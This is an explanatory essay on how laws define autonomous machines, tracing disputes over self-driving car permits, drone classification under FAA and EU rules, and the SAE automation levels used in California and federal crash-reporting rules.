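# How the law defines autonomous systems, and where the definitions fail

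## What a legal definition of an autonomous machine has to do

An autonomous system is a machine or program that performs a task without a person directing each step. Drones, self-driving cars, some weapons and the software that screens job or loan applications all fit that description to some degree, and governments regulate them under separate laws. Each law has to define the systems it covers, because its permits, bans and reporting duties apply only to those systems. The definition can also affect who pays after an accident. Legislators disagree on how much human involvement means a system no longer counts as autonomous. They now have two newer terms to define. An "AI agent" is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools such as browsers, code or payment accounts. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time.

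A dispute from December 2016 shows why the wording of a definition matters. California required a permit to test any car that could drive "without the active physical control or monitoring" of a person. The ride-hailing company Uber put self-driving cars on San Francisco streets without a permit, each with a driver and an engineer in the front seats. Uber's Anthony Levandowski argued that the law did not apply because the cars could not drive unmonitored (Fortune, *Uber Fires Back at California DMV in Self-Driving Car Spat*, 2016). The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) disagreed and revoked the registration of 16 cars, and Uber pulled them from the city (The Christian Science Monitor, *Uber vs. California*).

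### The four parts of a definition

California's definition has four parts, and a dispute can start at any of them. The first is the object covered, meaning the class of things the law could apply to, which here is motor vehicles on public roads. The second is the classification test, which separates those vehicles by whether they can drive without a person controlling or monitoring them. The third is who applies the test. Usually the maker applies it first, because it must decide whether to file for a permit, and a regulator or court gets involved later if it disagrees. The fourth is the consequence, which may be a licence, a reporting duty, a ban or liability.

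Who applies the test matters a good deal. Uber and the DMV read the same words, and each acted on its own reading. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, which contains the state's current rules, says the department may use any relevant information to decide whether a car is in the category, including demonstrations by the manufacturer, reports from other agencies and press coverage, so a company can't keep its car out just by describing it modestly.

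Legislators who want to require permits or impose bans put those rules next to the definition. But liability mostly comes from older, more general law, in one of three ways.

Negligence is injuring someone by failing to take reasonable care. IP Intelligence Report's *The Reasonable Computer* explains that California courts divide damages by each defendant's percentage of fault, and may count the violation of a statute when they assign it. A machine's legal classification can therefore affect a negligence case, because a company that lacked a required permit may start from a worse position. But negligence requires that someone was careless, and Lemley and Casey (2019) point out that a robot can do harm even when its owner did nothing wrongful.

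Product liability applies to whoever made or sold the product. A claim of design defect alleges that the product was unreasonably dangerous as designed, and the injured person often tries to prove it by pointing to a safer design the maker could have used. A claim of failure to warn alleges that the maker did not tell users about a danger they needed to know of. If a car steers itself but needs a watchful driver, someone injured by it might claim a design defect because the car should have checked whether the driver was watching, or a failure to warn because the car's name and manual led the driver to think watching was unnecessary.

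The remaining route is vicarious liability, which is responsibility for another's acts. An employer pays for the harm that an employee wrongfully does on the job, even if the employer was careful. It is much less clear whether this doctrine can apply when a machine takes the employee's place, because it normally requires a wrong committed by a person, and the law does not treat a machine as a person.

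### Kinds of classification test

Most of the tests in use are one of the following, or a mixture:

- Human role: what must or can a person do while the system runs? California's question about control and monitoring is a test of this kind.
- Function performed: what does the machine do? The DMV's current rules define an "automated driving system" as one that can perform the entire task of driving, whether or not a driver sits in the driver's seat.
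- Maker's stated intent: what did the maker set out to build? The same rules cover a vehicle "designed with the goal of" driving itself, so an unfinished prototype counts.
- Use: what does somebody do with it? Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, cites San Francisco and Boston, which banned official use of facial recognition for law enforcement.
- Measurable proxy: how large is some number that stands in for the risk? The European Union's Digital Services Act singles out online platforms with 45 million users a month, an example that Adams, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Technologies of our Time*, compare with the computing-power thresholds in newer AI laws.

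Legal tests of autonomy fail in different ways. A maker can change the result of a test based on the human's role by putting a person in the seat. A test based on what the machine is capable of may not cover a machine that works badly. In Schuett's example, a law that defined AI by its success at reaching goals would not cover a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians. Uber made a similar argument, in effect that its cars did not yet drive well enough to count. A test based on the maker's intent would cover such cars. The DMV's rules address the human-role problem by providing that a person who monitors a test vehicle does not change its status. But the best evidence of what a maker intended is in the maker's own files.

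Proxies are the easiest criteria to check, but they are also the most likely to stop tracking what they stand for. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes computing power as a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are themselves a proxy for risk.

The words "automated" and "autonomous" are little help in choosing among these tests. Engineers often use "automated" for a machine that follows a fixed procedure and "autonomous" for one that chooses its own way to a goal, but usage varies, and the law does not distinguish the two. Uber called its cars "self-driving" while denying that they were "autonomous". The DMV now defines an "autonomous vehicle" as one with an "automated driving system". The international vocabulary standard for robotics, ISO 8373, ties the degree of autonomy to the quality of a robot's decision-making and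 its independence from humans but, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *Nobody Knows What a Robot Is* (2026) points out, offers little guidance on how to assess either.

### Covering too much and too little

Schuett judges a definition against the objective of the law that contains it. A definition is over-inclusive if it covers cases that do not need regulating for that objective, and under-inclusive if it leaves out cases that do. The same wording can therefore suit one statute but not another.

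Two recent bills in the US Congress have the second fault. Senators Cassidy and Coons introduced the Humanoid ROBOT Act in November 2025 to reduce the national security risk from humanoid robots made in certain countries. It covers robots with a head, torso, arms and legs, or any configuration that "resembles a human silhouette". Several companies now sell robots with two arms on a wheeled base. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, notes that these could leak data or accept remote commands just as a walking robot could, yet a court would have to decide whether they resemble a human silhouette. The GUARD Act of 2026 is more precise but worse for reducing the security risk, because it refers to robots that move on "2 or 4 articulated limbs", which clearly excludes wheeled and six-legged robots.

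The European Commission's 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act drew the opposite complaint. It defined an AI system as software that used any of a list of techniques and generated outputs, such as predictions or decisions, for objectives set by humans. *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (2021) objected that this would turn almost all existing and future software into "AI". The objection is strong if the definition is read alone. Schuett answered, in a revised version of his paper, that the definition was an "empty shell" because the heavy duties fell only on systems that also appeared in a separate list of high-risk uses. That seems right, since an overly broad definition does little harm where no serious consequences follow from it, although a company's lawyers still have to read further to find out whether any do.

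Schuett's own remedy is to combine conditions. For instance, a law could regulate only facial recognition systems that are used for law enforcement and were built with supervised learning (training a program on labelled examples). Each condition excludes systems that the law has no need to cover, but it also gives makers a new way to avoid the law. In this example, a police force could buy a facial recognition system trained by another method, and the law would not apply to it.

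### Precise rules and flexible standards

Drafters can also choose how much to settle in advance. A rule, such as the 65-mile-per-hour speed limit used as an example in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000), fixes a result once certain facts are present. A standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, leaves more to whoever judges the case. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by timing, since lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a standard gets its content afterwards.

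The usual illustration comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. An ordinary car is clearly a vehicle. Bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes are not so clear. Hart called the clear cases the core of the word's meaning and the doubtful ones its "penumbra", and held that logic cannot decide the doubtful ones: somebody has to choose, and take responsibility for the choice. Human invention, he added, keeps producing more of them. The aeroplane was probably not a fanciful addition. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, traces the example to *McBoyle v. United States*, a 1931 case about whether a stolen aeroplane was a "vehicle" under a federal theft law. (The Supreme Court held that it was not.)

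Lon Fuller, Hart's opponent in the debate, attacked the core instead of the edge. He imagined local patriots who want to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule should keep it out. Fuller concluded that nobody can apply a rule without asking what it is for. Schauer thinks that this goes too far. The truck is a good counterexample only because the word "vehicle" plainly covers it; if the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies, nobody would have thought of the rule. Because words have meaning apart from a rule's purpose, they can give a clear answer that is also a bad one. Drafters therefore have two separate problems: doubtful cases at the edge and foolish results in the core. More precise wording helps only with the doubtful cases.

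The park's managers might now want to regulate delivery robots. They could forbid any powered machine heavier than 25 kilograms. Anyone with a scale could check whether a machine is allowed before setting out, but the rule would keep out a motorised wheelchair and let in a 20-kilogram robot fast enough to knock a child over. The managers could instead forbid any machine that endangers visitors. That rule would get both cases right, but the robot's owner might not know whether it is allowed until a warden or a judge decides.

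### Whether to define at all

Bryan Casey and Mark Lemley (2020), the most thorough sceptics, doubt in *You Might Be a Robot* that there is a "right" definition of robots or AI. The technologies are so varied and change so fast that even a careful definition may soon cover too much, cover too little or become irrelevant. They cite a California law that defined "bot" so broadly that it might count a smartphone's owner as one, and federal car safety standards that presume a human driver and so could keep self-driving cars off the road even if they were the safest drivers. They advise regulating verbs, not nouns, so that the law would forbid unsafe driving whether or not the car is a robot. Where a law must distinguish robots from other things, they would have courts do so case by case, using six functional criteria.

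Judging conduct without defining the machine is attractive for harm that has already happened, because a court hearing a negligence claim can ask whether somebody was careless without first deciding what to call the machine. But rules about conduct still tend to need defined terms. A rule against unsafe driving has to apply to a driver, and the safety standards that Casey and Lemley criticise went wrong over the word "driver". Schuett also objects that leaving the definition to judges only shifts the work to them, because their case law would have to be as clear and well aimed as a statute.

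The advice is much weaker for duties that begin before anything has gone wrong. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that nobody can enforce or obey a rule about a category of product without some way to tell whether a given product belongs to it. If the boundary is vague, cautious companies comply when they don't have to, and others break the law without meaning to. In 2016 the DMV wanted Uber to apply for a permit and, later, to report crashes. A ban on unsafe driving would have given it no grounds to ask for either when Uber's cars first went out.

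Casey and Lemley allow for this. Where a law must have a definition, they want it to be short-lived and written by regulators instead of legislators. That narrows the disagreement to who writes the definition and how often they revise it. Agencies can amend a definition faster than a legislature can, but they are more exposed to challenge in court. Their position in American federal law has also weakened since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, which ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. Congress may still give an agency the power to define a term if it does so expressly in the statute, so Adams and colleagues overstate the change when they conclude that Congress can no longer leave such definitions to agencies. California already works roughly this way at state level. A 2012 statute contains the broad test for an autonomous vehicle,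 and the DMV fills in the detail by regulation, which it last overhauled in April 2026, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

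## Drones: what counts as an aircraft, and whether it needs a pilot

United States federal aviation law has a much broader definition than California's. Under it, any "contrivance invented, used, or designed" for flight is an aircraft. Congress wrote an earlier version of those words in 1958, decades before consumer camera drones were on sale. Many of the requirements for aircraft, such as airworthiness certificates and licensed pilots, are written for machines with people in them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil flying, first had to establish that a small drone was an aircraft, and is now deciding whether a drone needs a pilot.

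### The Pirker case

On 17 October 2011 Raphael Pirker, a Swiss citizen, flew an electric model plane called a Ritewing Zephyr around the University of Virginia. The plane was 56 inches across, weighed less than five pounds and sold for $130. Its camera sent live video to Pirker on the ground, and a company was paying him for pictures of the campus and medical center. The FAA alleged that he flew it at heights between 10 and 1,500 feet, under a crane, through a tunnel with moving vehicles in it, close to an active heliport, and straight at a person on the sidewalk, who had to dodge. In June 2013 the agency ordered him to pay $10,000.

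The FAA noted in its penalty order, attached to the *Decisional Order* (2014) of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), that Pirker had no pilot certificate. But it charged him only under the regulation against operating an aircraft so carelessly or recklessly as to endanger life or property. Pirker appealed to the NTSB, which hears challenges to FAA penalties. He asked for a dismissal, arguing that the Zephyr was a model aircraft and that no binding rule covered model aircraft.

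The administrative judge, Patrick Geraghty, agreed with him in March 2014. If the FAA's definition were right, he wrote, anyone who threw a paper plane or a toy balsa glider could be subject to federal flight rules, an argument he called "risible". He also noted that since 1981 the FAA had asked model flyers to follow safety guidelines voluntarily, which made little sense if binding rules already applied to them. The FAA had never required them to get the registration and airworthiness certificates that an aircraft needs.

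In a 2007 policy notice, the FAA left hobbyists under the voluntary guidelines but declared that a model flown for "business purposes" was an unmanned aircraft system, which needed special certification. Geraghty noticed that the FAA alleged in its penalty order that Pirker was paid. The allegation would have been unnecessary if every model plane was already an aircraft. He concluded that the FAA was using it to reclassify the Zephyr from a model to an unmanned aircraft system, relying on a notice that was not legally binding.

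The full NTSB reversed him that November. Its *Opinion and Order* (2014) called the definitions "as broad as they are clear" and found no exception for models or for machines with nobody aboard. Pirker had argued that people "use" an aircraft for flight only by flying in it. The Board answered that someone who buys a drone to take photographs, or just for fun, is also using it for flight. It pointed out that Congress in 1958 had included contrivances "hereafter invented", and that FAA regulations treat kites and unmanned balloons as aircraft even though separate rules govern them. The voluntary guidelines did not exempt model flyers, because the FAA could refrain from charging them without giving up its power to do so.

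The Board did not say how its reading applies to the paper plane. Presumably it makes a paper plane an aircraft, but that matters very little under a rule that forbids only endangering people. Schuett defends the EU's draft definition of AI by arguing that a broad definition does little harm if the duty attached to it is narrow, and the same argument works here. The Board's broad definition is harder to defend when other duties depend on it. By the same reasoning, the Zephyr should have had a registration number and an airworthiness certificate, and the Board conceded only that some regulations "may not be logically applicable" to recreational models.

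The Board sent the case back for a hearing on whether Pirker had flown recklessly, but the hearing never took place. He settled for $1,100 on 16 January 2015 without admitting guilt, according to the law firm Thompson Coburn (2015). The FAA won on the definition, but nobody ruled on whether the flight was reckless. The Board also did not address the FAA's view that only a machine flown for noncommercial purposes could be a "model aircraft", as the law firm Jones Day (2014) noted.

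### The exemption for hobbyists

Congress had already taken much the same view. A 2012 statute barred the FAA from making "any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft" that met certain conditions. The aircraft had to be flown strictly for hobby or recreation, and it could normally weigh no more than 55 pounds. The flyer had to keep it in sight, give way to manned aircraft and follow the safety guidelines of a national modelling organisation. The FAA could still act against anyone who endangered other air traffic, so the statute would not have protected a flight like the one the FAA accused Pirker of making.

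The hobby condition depends on the purpose of the flight, not on the machine. Purpose was once a fair guide to risk, because hobbyists mostly flew at club fields under club rules, while someone flying for a customer was likely to fly near buildings and people. Cheap camera drones made it a poor guide, since the same drone could pose the same danger to people nearby whether it was flown for fun or for business. In a 2014 interpretation of the statute, the FAA said that using a model aircraft to check whether crops needed water was recreation if the crops were grown for personal enjoyment, but not if they were part of a commercial farm.

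Yet until August 2016 a business generally needed an individual exemption from the FAA and a drone operator licensed to fly manned aircraft, while a hobbyist needed neither. The test was also hard to apply, because a police officer watching a drone cannot see why somebody is flying it. The purpose might also change after the flight, as when a hobbyist takes a picture for fun and sells it a month later. Geraghty had complained that the 2007 notice did not make clear whether a single paid flight counted as "business".

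The FAA dealt with the commercial half of the problem in 2016 through rules called Part 107, which let people qualify to fly small drones for work by passing a written test. Its attempt to regulate hobbyists was less successful. In December 2015 it had ordered owners of drones weighing more than 0.55 pounds (250 grams) to register online, pay $5 and mark the drone with a number. John Taylor, a hobbyist in the Washington area, challenged the order in court and represented himself.

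The FAA's defence followed from *Pirker*. The agency argued that federal law had long forbidden people to fly unregistered aircraft, that models were aircraft, and that it was only ending its practice of not enforcing the requirement against them. In *Taylor v. Huerta* (2017) the federal appeals court in Washington rejected this argument, because the registration scheme was a rule about model aircraft and Congress had forbidden such rules in 2012. "Statutory interpretation does not get much simpler", wrote Judge Brett Kavanaugh. The court accepted that registration might improve safety, but said that only Congress could change the statute.

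Congress did so twice, first in December 2017, when it restored the registration requirement in a defence act about seven months after the ruling. In October 2018 it repealed the 2012 exemption and wrote a narrower one. Recreational flyers must now register any drone over 250 grams, pass a free safety test, get permission to fly in the controlled airspace around many airports and stay below 400 feet elsewhere. A flight that breaks any of the conditions loses the exemption. Purpose is still part of the definition, but much less depends on it than in 2012.

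It can still produce odd results for the smallest drones. The owner of a 249-gram drone does not have to register it to fly for fun, but must register it before using it to photograph a house for sale. An FAA task force worked out the 250-gram limit in 2015 by estimating how heavy a falling drone must be to kill someone. Manufacturers soon designed products around it. In 2019 DJI, the largest drone maker, released the 249-gram Mavic Mini, along with a 199-gram version for Japan, where the limit was then 200 grams. This was hardly an abuse of the limit, because a lighter drone does less damage when it falls on someone, and that is the risk the limit was based on.

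The European Union went further than Congress and stopped classifying drone flights by purpose. Under its Regulation 2019/947, most low-risk flights belong to an "open" category that needs no advance approval. To qualify, the drone must weigh less than 25 kilograms, stay within the pilot's sight and keep below 120 metres, among other conditions. A photographer who starts charging for flights stays in the same category, though national authorities may grant hobbyists in model aircraft clubs their own terms.

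### Whether a drone needs a pilot

Neither *Pirker* nor the hobby exemption had much to do with autonomy. Pirker was steering the Zephyr himself. Once a drone can follow a route or avoid obstacles by itself, regulators also have to decide what a person must still be able to do.

Under Article 8 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, an aircraft "capable of being flown without a pilot" may fly without one over another country only with that country's special permission. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets standards under the treaty, treats this as covering aircraft with no pilot on board, which it divides by the human role. Somebody flies a "remotely piloted aircraft" from a remote station, while an "autonomous aircraft" "does not allow pilot intervention in the management of the flight". In 2011 ICAO said that only the remotely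 piloted kind could join international civil aviation in the foreseeable future, and it wrote its standards for those, so the standards still require a pilot.

EU law also looks at the human's role, but it classifies the flight instead of the aircraft. An "autonomous operation" is one in which the drone flies "without the remote pilot being able to intervene". Automatic flight is different, because the EU's general aviation law defines a remote pilot as a person who either works the controls or, when the drone flies automatically, monitors its course while "remaining able to intervene and change the course at any time". So a drone on a programmed survey route still has a pilot if someone is watching and can take over. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, allows automatic flight in every category but does not allow autonomous flight in the open category. A company that wants to fly autonomously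 must get approval first, and because nobody can act as the pilot, it must allocate the pilot's tasks in its own procedures.

This test can classify drones differently from how most engineers would. A crude drone with no radio link that follows three programmed points is operating autonomously, while a far more capable one that plans its own way around obstacles is not, provided that somebody has a working override. EASA's explanation for the public is closer to engineers' usage. It describes an autonomous drone as one that uses artificial intelligence to cope with unforeseen events. That definition depends on what the machine can do, and it would reverse both classifications. But the regulation's wording seems better for deciding who needs advance approval, because authorities don't check flights in the open category beforehand and so depend on having a person there who can stop a flight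 that is going wrong.

Under EASA's guidance, a drone that loses its radio link in flight does not become autonomous just because nobody can reach it; otherwise any drone could change category by accident. Drones are harder to classify when one person supervises twenty at once. That person could intervene in any one of them, but perhaps not in time if three fail together, and the phrase "able to intervene" does not specify how many drones are too many.

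American law avoided that question by requiring one pilot for each drone. Part 107 generally bars a person from flying more than one at a time, and every flight must have a "remote pilot in command". Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Remote pilot in command* section, that person is "directly responsible" for how the drone is flown, has the "final authority" over it, and must ensure that it will pose no undue hazard if it goes out of control for any reason. The pilot keeps these duties when the flight is automated and, according to a glossary published by the National Academies, must be able to take command even of a preprogrammed flight that is "completely autonomous". In the EU that flight would count as automatic, so the two legal systems use the word "autonomous" differently.

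A rule like this suits a photographer working alone but is awkward for a business with a fleet, because the person flying remains responsible even when a company sent them. DroneLife (2025), a trade publication, complained that permissions meant for a whole company had to be in one employee's name, and so became that employee's liability.

### Moving responsibility to the company

In August 2025 the FAA proposed separate rules, Part 108, for drones that fly beyond the sight of anyone on the ground. The rules would cover deliveries, crop spraying, surveys and similar work at or below 400 feet, by drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds including their load. Companies would need a permit for lower-risk work and a certificate, with closer FAA oversight, for larger fleets or heavier or faster aircraft. A package-delivery permit would be limited to 100 drones, according to Pilot Institute, a training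 company.

The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes two positions that would exist in place of a remote pilot in command (BVLOS stands for "beyond visual line of sight"). An operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety and security, including making sure that flights meet all the regulations and staff are properly trained. Flight coordinators would oversee the aircraft directly and intervene when safety requires it. Neither would need an FAA pilot certificate. According to Pilot Institute, a coordinator would need five hours' experience with the particular model of drone and could watch several drones at once, using simplified controls that leave most of the flying to the drone.

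The FAA's proposed text, as Pilot Institute quotes it, makes the supervisor "directly responsible" for the safety and security of every drone's flights, and the "final authority" over them. Part 107 uses almost the same words about the pilot, but the supervisor is a manager who may not be watching any of the flights. The coordinator, whose role is closest to a pilot's, has only "tactical oversight".

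If a flight breaks the rules, the company would be the first to answer for it. It holds the permit or certificate, and the trade site Commercial UAV News reads the proposal as making it primarily responsible for having qualified people on every mission. The supervisor's position is less clear. "Final authority" over every drone might mean that the FAA could pursue the supervisor personally, or it might only describe a job inside the company. Either way, the FAA can suspend or revoke the certificate of a pilot who flies dangerously, but a coordinator would have no certificate to lose, so the agency would have to rely mainly on fines and on the threat to the company's authorisation.

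There is a good argument for the change. When software chooses the route and the drone hits a power line, there may be no individual at fault, and blaming the nearest employee would not make the next flight safer. The company chose the system and can replace it. Britain takes a similar approach to cars, giving a licensed operator duties for a vehicle that has no "user-in-charge". In *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, the drone industry association AUVSI welcomed the two positions as "clear lines of accountability". That is probably too generous while the supervisor's own legal exposure is uncertain. A supervisor who answers for 100 drones might also understand little about the software that flies them.

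These rules don't directly decide who pays when a delivery drone injures someone, because that claim would normally arise under state law, but they could affect the claim. Under Part 107, the simplest way to recover money from the company is through vicarious liability, which requires an employee who did something wrong. Under Part 108, the company would have duties of its own, and an injured person could use a breach of one as evidence of negligence without having to prove that a pilot was careless.

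Many of the objections came from people who still want a pilot. FLYING, an aviation magazine, reported that pilots of manned aircraft considered the training and oversight for drone operators too lax. Some drone businesses had almost the opposite complaint, that the FAA was forcing automation on them. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), they warned that coordinators would give high-level commands through automated systems and could not control an aircraft directly. The FAA also planned to stop issuing the waivers that now let companies fly drones out of sight under Part 107. The rules would then be under-inclusive, because a business whose pilots steer by hand would have no category to fly in. One counter-proposal, published by DroneXL (2025), would add a category for low-risk, "non-autonomous" flights under a certificated pilot. It counts drones on simple preprogrammed routes as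 non-autonomous, which is close to the EU's idea of automatic flight.

The proposal would also change who gives way to whom. At present a drone must yield to every manned aircraft. Under Part 108, away from airports, busy airspace and the most crowded areas, a manned aircraft that does not broadcast its position electronically would have to yield to the drone. Priority would then depend partly on an aircraft's equipment, and no longer only on whether someone is aboard. The FAA thought this contentious enough to ask for more comments on it in January 2026. By then the docket for the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2025) listed more than a million comments on the whole proposal.

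A presidential order of June 2025 called for the final rule by February 2026, according to EAA (2025), an association of recreational pilots. The FAA sent a final version to the White House's regulatory office on 10 July 2026, but its substance was not public, Harrison (2026) noted in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that it was still under review on 3 December, four days before Congress's deadline. Until a final rule takes effect, Part 107, which requires a remote pilot in command, still governs small commercial drones, and companies need a waiver to fly them out of sight.

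## Driver assistance or self-driving: the SAE levels in American law

Under Part 107, every small commercial drone has a pilot, however much of the flying the software does. Car regulators needed a finer distinction because some companies were selling software to help a driver while others were building software to replace one. American regulators turned to J3016, an engineering standard that SAE International (formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers) first issued in 2014. The standard sorts driving features into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation).

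The most important boundary in law is between Levels 2 and 3. At Levels 1 and 2, a car has a driver assistance system, which a human driver must supervise. From Level 3 up, it has an automated driving system, which performs the whole driving task while engaged.

### How SAE assigns a level

J3016, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), bases its levels on the "dynamic driving task", which means steering, controlling speed, and watching the road and responding to what happens on it. The task does not include choosing the destination. J3016 assigns levels to features rather than to cars, so one car can have features at several levels, and the level at which it is operating at any moment depends on which of them are engaged.

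An engineer can work out a feature's level in four steps:

1. If the feature continuously controls either steering or speed, it is at least Level 1. If it controls both, it is at least Level 2. Automatic emergency braking does not count, because it acts only for a moment.
2. If the driver must watch the road, the feature goes no higher than Level 2. If the system does the watching and responding as well, it performs the whole driving task and is at least Level 3.
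3. If a person must be ready to take over when the system fails or requests it, the feature is Level 3. If the system can bring the car to a safe stop without anyone's help, it is at least Level 4.
4. If the feature works only within a limited operational design domain (the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it was designed for), it stays at Level 4. A Level 5 feature can drive wherever a competent person could.

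Suppose a carmaker builds a feature that steers and brakes in highway traffic jams. It is Level 2 if the driver has to watch the road, Level 3 if the driver may watch a film but must take the wheel when a warning sounds, and Level 4 if the car can pull over safely when nobody responds. All three versions might use the same cameras and much of the same software, because the level depends on the job that the maker leaves to the human.

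The level therefore records what the maker designed the feature to do, not how well the feature does it. In SAE's example, a person who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control, a Level 1 feature, is still the driver, though a negligent one. SAE also warns against calling a Level 4 feature Level 2 merely because a test driver supervises it during development. A shuttle that drives slowly around a campus with nobody at the wheel can be Level 4, while a far more capable system that can drive throughout a city is Level 2 if its maker requires a driver to watch.

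The April 2021 edition, which SAE produced with the International Organization for Standardization, appears to be the latest. SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) describes its main changes as a clearer distinction between Levels 3 and 4 and new terms for remote support. In April 2025 SAE added *Taxonomy and Definitions for Truck and Bus Automated Vehicle Systems*, a short companion document in which the level also depends on the feature engaged.

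Level 3 is still the hardest level to define. In *SAE J3016 Fifty shades of gray from L2 to L3*, a collection of comments by analysts at S&P Global Mobility, MacRae and Khan (2023) complained that the standard does not settle what a Level 3 driver may do while the car drives, or how much warning the driver should get before taking over. One of the analysts, Jeremy Carlson, replied that SAE meant J3016 to give engineers a common vocabulary and never intended it as a regulation.

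### Uber's argument and California's answer

California's 2012 statute is older than J3016 and did not mention levels. It used a test of control and monitoring, and it expressly excluded driver aids, such as adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, that cannot drive a car without human monitoring. The DMV's first testing rules, which Autoblog's *Autonomous car regulations California* (2014) reprints, used much the same test.

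In December 2016, Levandowski argued in effect that Uber's cars belonged among these driver aids because they still needed someone to watch them. He compared them to Tesla's Autopilot, for which the DMV required no permit.

The definition, read alone, gives this argument some support. But the same statute requires a company to test an autonomous vehicle with a driver in the seat who monitors the car and can take over immediately. If monitoring took a car out of the definition, those testing rules would have applied to almost nothing. Uber's reading would also have postponed the permit requirement until the software could drive safely by itself, when little testing would remain to be done.

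The permit cost only $150. Its main burden was that holders had to report crashes and the occasions when a test driver took over from the software. No court ruled on Uber's argument. After the DMV revoked the cars' registrations, Uber moved them to Arizona, and it accepted a California permit in March 2017.

J3016 would have made the dispute easy to resolve. Uber was developing software to replace the driver, so its cars were prototypes of an automated driving system regardless of who was sitting in them. The California DMV moved towards that approach in stages. In March 2017 it proposed that a car should count as in autonomous mode when its technology was driving, "with or without a natural person actively monitoring" the road.

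In 2018 the California DMV replaced the capability test in its testing rules with the SAE levels. It defined an autonomous test vehicle as one that can do all the driving but needs somebody, in the car or at a remote station, to "continuously supervise" it. This covered Uber's cars, but it was clumsy because the need for continuous supervision also defines a Level 2 car. The DMV's *Adopted Regulatory Text* (2020) still excluded systems that could not drive for long without "active monitoring", so a prototype that needed watching could arguably meet both the definition and the exclusion.

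The DMV's April 2026 rules are better drafted. Under California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations*, what the maker intends the car to do counts as well as what it can already do, and the DMV measures both against Levels 3, 4 and 5 in the 2021 edition of J3016. California DMV's *Modified Regulatory Text* (2026) shows that the department struck out the requirement of continuous supervision. Since a person monitoring a test car no longer affects its status, Uber could not make its 2016 argument under these rules.

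California legislators were also looking for a new definition, and a 2017 bill contained two alternatives. One would have limited the category to vehicles "operated without the active physical control or monitoring" of a human, which was almost exactly the reading Uber wanted. The other used levels of automation. Neither became law, but the statute as printed in a later bill (California Legislature, 2025) refers to Level 3 and above. A separate state law, passed in 2022, uses SAE's definition of Level 2 to identify the features that carmakers may not market as making a car autonomous.

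California's rules on testing and traffic violations depend on the category. A company needs a permit and $5 million of financial cover to test an autonomous vehicle on public roads. A 2024 law, AB 1777, also provides for "notices of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when such a car breaks a traffic rule. These go to the manufacturer, which must report them to the DMV within 72 hours unless the department sets another deadline. None of this applies at Level 2, where the person behind the wheel gets the ticket.

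### Two sets of reporting duties

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, used the SAE levels for a less demanding purpose in June 2021, when it ordered carmakers and the operators of automated cars to report certain crashes. The current version of the order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), adopts the SAE definitions by reference, so "Level 2" means the same thing in the order as in J3016.

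NHTSA also ruled out Uber's argument. Under its order, a system that can perform the whole driving task is an automated driving system "regardless of the presence of a safety operator". The same is true of a prototype if its developer intends it to perform the whole task when finished.

A company must report a crash if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it. The duties then depend on the level:

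| Result of the crash | Level 2 driver assistance | Automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a car hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle has to be towed, with none of the above | No report | Report within five days |
| Only property damage, probably above $1,000 | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |
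| Only property damage of $1,000 or less | No report | Monthly report if the automated car was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or an object |

Level 1 systems are exempt from reporting. A company that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

NHTSA loosened these duties in April 2025. Before then, companies had one day to make the first report of a serious crash. They also had to report any property damage, however small, involving an automated driving system, and any Level 2 crash after which a vehicle was towed. The law firm Sidley, in *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, judged that the amendment "significantly eases" some of the obligations but keeps the order's basic structure. The amended order took effect in June 2025 and runs until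 April 2028. It was still in force when NHTSA described it in official paperwork in May 2026.

NHTSA can rely on the levels manufacturers assign to their own systems more safely than California can. A company that calls its system Level 2 avoids reporting minor crashes to NHTSA, but it still has to report deaths and serious injuries. In California, the same label takes the car out of the permit system. The 2025 amendment did, however, widen the gap between the two federal categories, because companies no longer have to report a Level 2 crash that wrecks a car without setting off an airbag or hurting anyone.

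### Tesla's Level 2 "Full Self-Driving"

Tesla took the position Uber had tried to take, with more success. In late 2020 it was testing a feature that let its cars steer, turn and stop on city streets. Its lawyers wrote to the DMV that the feature was Level 2 and would still be Level 2 in its final release, because the driver would remain responsible for watching the road. Tesla therefore needed no permit to let customers use it. It sold the feature as part of a $10,000 package called "Full Self-Driving Capability".

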